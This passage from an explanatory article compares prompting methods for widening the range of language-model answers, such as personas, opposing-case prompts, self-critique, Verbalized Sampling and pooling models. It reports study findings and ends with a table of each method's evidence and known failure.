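Part of the difference in reasons may come from the form of the answers. The models had to give a position and a brief explanation, while the web justifications were quotations from whole articles, whose writers had room to tell a story or appeal to the reader's sympathy. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, sorted the justifications and may have misclassified some. The result describes only what models offer by default. Chowdhury and colleagues did not test whether a persona or a request to argue the opposite would bring out more moral and practical reasons.

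They did test a negated version of each question, such as whether free university education is not beneficial to the economy. A consistent model would reverse its answer. GPT-4.1 nano's most common answer was still "support" on more than a third of the debate questions it had originally supported, and about a quarter of the survey questions. Gemini did this much less often. People also answer reversed survey questions inconsistently, and a "no" to a negative question can be ambiguous. Asking for the case against a car ban is therefore a better way to get the other side than asking whether cities should not ban cars, which may just produce another "yes".

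### How the methods compare

The studies used different questions, models and scores, so their figures can't rank the methods. The direct comparisons include personas but not opposing-case prompts, whose effect on the range of answers is therefore harder to place. The table lists what each method changes, the best evidence for it and its main known failure:

| Method | What it varies | Best evidence | Known failure |
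|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The random draws | Solved more programming tasks than self-repair in a small model | Often returns the default idea again |
| Personas, one per session | The starting point | Brought GPT-4o level with people in combinations of fitness ideas | Each session becomes narrower, and groups become stereotyped |
| Opposing-case prompt | The verdict | Models argued clearly against their usual positions | The reply may only rebut the original reasons |
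| Self-critique | What the model looks for in its answer | Brought up failed replications that a first answer had left out | The model may stay close to its answer, give in or invent faults |
| Chain-of-thought prompting for ideas | How the ideas in a list differ | Raised GPT-4o's combinations from 85 to 152 without personas | Revising finished ideas achieves little |
| Verbalized Sampling | The number of answers per reply and how typical they are | Raised variety in creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times over single requests | Adds much less to a plain list |
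| Multilingual prompting | The language and the cultural details | Beat personas with jobs in four models | May not match the views of real speakers |
| "Avoid the obvious answer" | The first choice | Moved models off their default answers | Sends everyone to the same second answer |
| A random number from outside | Which answer the model picks | Spread copies of a model about as well as dice | Adds no new answers |
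| Specific details | The facts the model reasons from | Changed the usual advice in Collier's study | The user has to know the details |
| Pooling several models | Which model answers | Covered 73.9% of the main arguments in newspaper debates | Still misses many arguments that only one person made |
| Web search | Who wrote the text | Gave more varied information than all 27 models tested | The reader has to sort and check the pages |
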